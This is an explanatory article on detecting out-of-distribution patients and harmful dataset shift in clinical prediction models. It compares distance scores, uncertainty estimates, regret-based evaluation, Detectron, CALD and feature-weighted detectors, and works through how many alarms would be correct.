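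To find out why distance scores fail, Li and colleagues trained a domain classifier on each network's features. On the harder datasets, even this classifier couldn't fully separate ID from OOD images, so no score computed from those features could. They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated the two groups, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing the shift in advance. In the intensive-care tables, a large difference in height is likewise lost among hundreds of other columns.

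### Larger models, more data and exposure to outliers

Detection improves slowly with network size. On new ImageNet classes, the share of OOD images that MSP accepts at the 95% threshold falls from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest one tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. For that network, the domain classifier's error (one minus its AUROC) was still more than 5%. Some of the improvement may come from pretraining data rather than size, because among 54 networks, detection improved sharply for those whose pretraining data included the larger image collection from which the OOD images came.

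Epistemic uncertainty has a different problem in that it shrinks as familiar data accumulates. Suppose a logistic regression estimates a slope with a standard deviation of 0.2 after training on 1,000 patients, and 0.02 after training on 100,000 from the same domain. For a new patient five standard deviations from the mean on that feature, the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds falls from 1.0 to 0.1, although the patient is as unusual as before. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a Bayesian classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, its detection of OOD images got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

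This is a strong objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect novelty, but a weaker one to using it to warn of errors. If the relation between measurements and risk also holds for unusual patients, and a model has learned it from 100,000 records, then low uncertainty about those patients is justified. It is unjustified only if the relation changes outside the training domain or the model has the wrong form.

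Outlier exposure trains the network to classify the ID images and to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees images from a separate collection of outliers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the familiar classes in a different style or with added noise. For a hospital that wants a model to keep working on slightly different patients, that loss of accuracy would outweigh the better detection.

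Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar limit. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice.

Even a perfect model of the ID data isn't necessarily the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature that has a mean of 0 in the ID data and 2 in the OOD data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The correct density model scores inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre of the ID data far below 0 effectively ranks inputs by the feature's value, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

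The paper advises deciding first whether a model should keep working under a shift or flag it. It points out that for images from different hospitals, people may prefer a model that still works to one that reports a difference. To detect shifts, it recommends methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Such methods would solve the problem of recognising new domains, but not of knowing when to distrust a prediction.

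### Measuring avoidable error instead

Paplhám and colleagues propose evaluating epistemic uncertainty by regret, which is the expected error of a prediction minus the expected error of the best possible prediction for the same input. With squared error, regret is the avoidable part of the error in the table of three patients. A good score should rank the misjudged patient first and needn't distinguish the other two.

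To evaluate a score, they reject the inputs with the highest uncertainty and compute the average regret of the rest. They repeat this for every share of accepted inputs and take the area under the curve, scaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. Selective prediction, an older test, uses the total error instead of the regret. It would also reject the ambiguous patient, because a prediction of 50% is often wrong even when nobody could do better.

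If someone wants to limit both the total error and the regret of the accepted predictions, the best rule rejects inputs with a high value of

(1 − λ) × unavoidable error + λ × regret

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this is equivalent to selective prediction, and at λ = 1 only regret counts.

They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on each task and calculated the rank correlations between the tasks:

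| Images | Regret and OOD detection | Regret and selective prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.18 (near OOD), 0.04 (far OOD) | 0.96 |
| Five specialised collections, such as tree species (median) | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Faces labelled with apparent age | 0.64 (near OOD), 0.47 (far OOD) | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing a method by its OOD results is therefore almost like choosing at random if the aim is to find avoidable errors. The ranking of methods by regret is itself stable on this dataset, with a correlation of 0.93 between two repetitions of the experiment.

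A hospital can't calculate regret, because that requires the true probability of each label. The researchers estimated it from many people's labels for the same image, but a hospital sees only one outcome per patient, such as death or survival. Selective prediction needs only these ordinary outcomes and gives a similar ranking on most of these datasets, so it is a practical substitute. But both tests used images from the familiar domain, and a score that finds errors there may miss them in a new domain. Checking this requires outcomes from the new domain.

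### Does uncertainty rise where predictions get worse?

One reply to the wrong-question argument is that a deployed model's uncertainty scores should warn of errors rather than novelty. If the model predicts new patients well, its low uncertainty is correct, and an OOD test should not count this as a failure.

Meijerink and colleagues treated predicting errors and recognising a new domain as separate requirements. A model should perform better on patients for whom its uncertainty is lower, and its uncertainty should be higher for unfamiliar patients. To test the first requirement, they removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and recalculated performance on the rest. Ensembles did best on this test but were poor at flagging left-out groups.

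Their results by admission type fit the reply. The ensembles' uncertainty was high for emergency patients, whose outcomes they predicted poorly, and low for planned admissions, whose outcomes they predicted well. The low uncertainty about planned admissions counts as an error in an OOD test, but it is useful to staff who want to know which predictions to trust, even if it only reflects a difference in case mix.

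The study by Ulmer and colleagues from the same year is evidence against relying on this. Their models predicted death with an AUROC of about 0.85 on ordinary test patients but only 0.71 to 0.74 on emergency patients, yet the models' uncertainty scores barely separated the two groups. The drop may be partly due to the small training set, in which only a few dozen planned patients had died. A comparison with a model trained on an equally small random sample would show how much, but the scores gave almost no warning of the drop, whatever its cause.

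Rejecting uncertain predictions can also do harm when one outcome is rare. Meijerink and colleagues show with artificial data that a model trained on unbalanced classes makes very confident predictions for the common class, so rejecting predictions by entropy removes a large share of the rare class. In a mortality model, the rare class is the patients who die. The remaining predictions could look excellent because the model no longer makes predictions for many of the patients who most need attention.

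### Can a model be made to disagree with itself?

Some newer methods try to test directly for harmful shifts, which make predictions worse. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which relies on the fact that many different classifiers can fit the same training data. These classifiers should mostly agree on patients like those in training. If it is easy to find a classifier that fits the training data but contradicts the deployed model on new patients, the training data don't determine what to predict for those patients.

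The test compares a small batch of N new, unlabelled patients with batches of familiar ones:

1. Train a second classifier of the same type as the deployed model. It should predict the training labels correctly but contradict the deployed model on the new batch.
2. Give each new patient a weight of 1/(N + 1) in training. With 50 patients, contradicting the model on all of them is worth 50/51, slightly less than one correct prediction on the training data.
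3. Stop if performance on familiar validation data drops by more than 5%.
4. Set aside the new patients on whom the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
5. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one of them contradicts the deployed model.
6. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with familiar patients in place of the new batch. Raise the alarm if the new batch has a higher disagreement rate than 95% of these repetitions.

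With two classes, the classifiers learn to contradict the deployed model by training on the opposite of its labels. With more classes, the loss is lower when a classifier gives the deployed model's label a low probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels. A variant of the test compares the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction instead of the disagreement rate.

The table shows how often the test raised a correct alarm on heart-disease records from other countries' health systems, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

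| Test | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Domain classifier | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Detectron's advantage is largest with very few patients. With 50 patients, a domain classifier does almost as well. The comparison with the ensemble is harder to interpret because Detectron used boosted trees on these records, while the ensemble used neural networks. On microscope images of tissue from a new hospital, Detectron detected the change in 97% of runs using ten images, compared with 42% for the best earlier method.

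Some evidence links disagreement to errors. On a shifted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as Ginsberg and colleagues removed the images on which the classifiers disagreed. But all three datasets in their main comparison involved shifts that made predictions much worse, so a test that reacted to any shift, harmful or not, could have achieved the same results.

### Harmful shifts in tabular foundation models

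Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to tabular foundation models and included harmless shifts in the evaluation. TabPFN and TabICL are both PFNs, or prior-fitted networks. Training a second copy of such a model for every test would take far too much computation, so their method, CALD, briefly adjusts only the decoder, the small final part that turns the internal representation into class probabilities.

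1. Set aside some labelled familiar rows, called the anchor set.
2. Record the model's predictions for a batch of 128 unlabelled rows.
3. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting its own recorded predictions for the batch.
4. Measure the final loss on the anchor set, then restore the decoder.
5. Do the same with 50 batches of familiar rows. Raise the alarm if the new batch leads to a lower anchor loss than about 95% of the familiar batches.

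A low anchor loss is the warning sign. When the batch resembles the anchor rows, contradicting the model on the batch also worsens the decoder's predictions for the anchor rows, so the anchor loss stays high. When the batch lies elsewhere in the model's representation, the decoder can contradict the model on the batch and still predict the anchor rows well, so the anchor loss falls. For settings fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

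The evaluation covers 14 datasets and 15 simpler signals. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 percentage points, which puts seven datasets in each group. A good monitor should raise the alarm on harmful shifts and stay silent on benign ones. These averages are calculated from their results for each dataset:

| Monitor | Correct alarms on harmful shifts | Correct silence on benign shifts |
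|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| MSP | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The distance scores flag most benign shifts, as expected, since they are designed to detect novelty. MSP does surprisingly well. Averaged over a batch, it detects as many harmful shifts as the better version of CALD, and it flags benign shifts only slightly more often than the worse version.

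Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best trade-off between the two aims. The TabICL version's averages support this, but its lead over MSP depends on one dataset, Adult income, where accuracy rises by 9.4 points after the shift and CALD is always silent while MSP never is. Without that dataset, the average silence is 0.50 for CALD and 0.52 for MSP. The researchers also chose the learning rates for these results using known OOD data, which a hospital wouldn't have, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

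CALD's results on medical tables are weaker than its averages. On records of diabetes patients, it flags at least 92% of batches even though accuracy rises by 2.3 points. On the heart-disease records, it detects the harmful shift in 71% of runs, whereas Detectron, with a different model, detected it every time with only 50 patients.

CALD's false alarms are expected in theory, because accuracy drops only when more inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, while CALD also reacts when inputs move between regions where the model is right. In an artificial test, shifting the data along the boundary between two classes by 0.7, 2.1 or 7.1 standard deviations was harmless. The smallest shift caused almost no alarms, but the two larger ones triggered CALD. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no monitor of this kind can respond only to harmful shifts.

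### Ignoring variables that don't matter

Another approach still looks for unusual patients but counts only variables that affect the prediction. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* does this with a random forest. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "heart rate above 110 and temperature below 36 °C". To measure a variable's importance, the method removes its condition from a rule and checks how much the outcomes of the matching training patients change.

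For a new patient, the method then finds the training patients who most consistently match the same rules when it relaxes one important condition at a time. The OOD score is the average distance to 50 or more of them. One version adds up the differences in the important variables, weighted by importance:

D(x, x*) = Σ w_s |x_s − x*_s|, summed over the important variables s

Dropping the unimportant columns removes a lot of noise. In the earlier example with 590 independent columns, a shift of two standard deviations in one column gives squared distance an AUROC of about 0.53. If the model relies on only five columns and the shifted column is one of them, squared distance over those five gives an AUROC of about 0.75. If the shifted column is height and height doesn't matter for survival, the shift doesn't affect the detector's score.

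The tests favoured the method, which concentrates on predictive features, because the researchers created anomalies in 61 regression datasets by altering the 10% of features that best predicted the outcome. The method ranked ahead of deep ensembles and most others when the anomalies changed how features combine or moved values outside the observed range. When the anomalies only stretched the tails of individual features, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked first, probably because the researchers had used that distance to decide which altered rows counted as anomalies. None of the tests measured whether predictions were worse for the flagged inputs.

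The paper defines the inputs it aims to detect by a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. But its score uses only the new input, so it can't detect such a change if the input looks ordinary. A feature's importance can also change in a new domain. For example, a model trained only on women can't learn that sex matters, so this method would give sex no weight, even if it mattered a lot for men seen later.

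### How many alarms would be right

Even a detector that works reasonably well can produce mostly false alarms when patients from a new domain are rare. Suppose they make up 2% of a hospital's next 10,000 patients, and the detector flags 15% of them and 5% of the others. It would flag 30 of the 200 patients from the new domain and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 6% of its 520 alarms would be correct.

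The next table keeps the 2% share and the 5% false-alarm rate and varies the detector. It assumes scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| AUROC | New patients flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.67 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 12% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 29% |

If 2% of patients are out-of-distribution, picking patients at random is right 2% of the time, and a score with an AUROC of 0.55, typical of splits on age or sex, barely improves on that. Even with a perfect ranking, 71% of alarms are false if the threshold flags 5% of familiar patients. If the score detects 15% of out-of-distribution patients, it can flag only about 0.3% of familiar patients for half the alarms to be right.

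If errors are more common than new patients, an alarm for errors will be right more often than an alarm for new patients that has the same detection and false-alarm rates. For example, if 10% of predictions are wrong and the alarm flags 15% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, a quarter of its alarms are correct. This is a practical reason to predict errors directly, although it doesn't make the errors in a new domain any easier to find.

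### One patient or a batch

A score that is nearly useless for single patients can still reveal that a whole group has changed. If a score is unrelated to the domain, the standard error of its AUROC with n familiar and m new patients is

SE = √[(n + m + 1) / (12nm)]

With 500 patients in each group, the standard error is 0.018. An AUROC of 0.55 is about 2.7 standard errors above chance (0.05/0.018), which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The hospital could be fairly confident that its patients have changed. Detectron and CALD also test batches, so their high detection rates aren't comparable with the AUROCs for single patients.

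This calculation assumes that everyone in the new batch comes from the new domain, as after a move to a different hospital. If only half do, the AUROC of the batch against familiar patients is 0.525, and the same certainty requires 2,000 patients in each group instead of 500. If 2% do, the AUROC is 0.501 and the same certainty requires more than a million in each group. A batch test therefore works well for detecting a change that affects most patients, but it won't detect a small new group among familiar ones.

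A significant result also doesn't mean that the shift is harmful. With enough patients, the test will detect a harmless change in average age. A hospital that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

Waiting for a large batch also reduces the need for a test that works without outcomes. A unit with ten admissions a day needs 50 days to collect 500 patients, and by then it knows whether most of them survived, so it can measure the model's performance directly. If 74 of the 500 die, which matches the death rate of the Boston emergency patients, the AUROC for predicting death has a standard error of about 0.04, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.72 would be clear. Tests without outcomes are therefore most useful when they work with a few dozen patients, or when the outcome takes months to appear, as with readmission or the return of a cancer.
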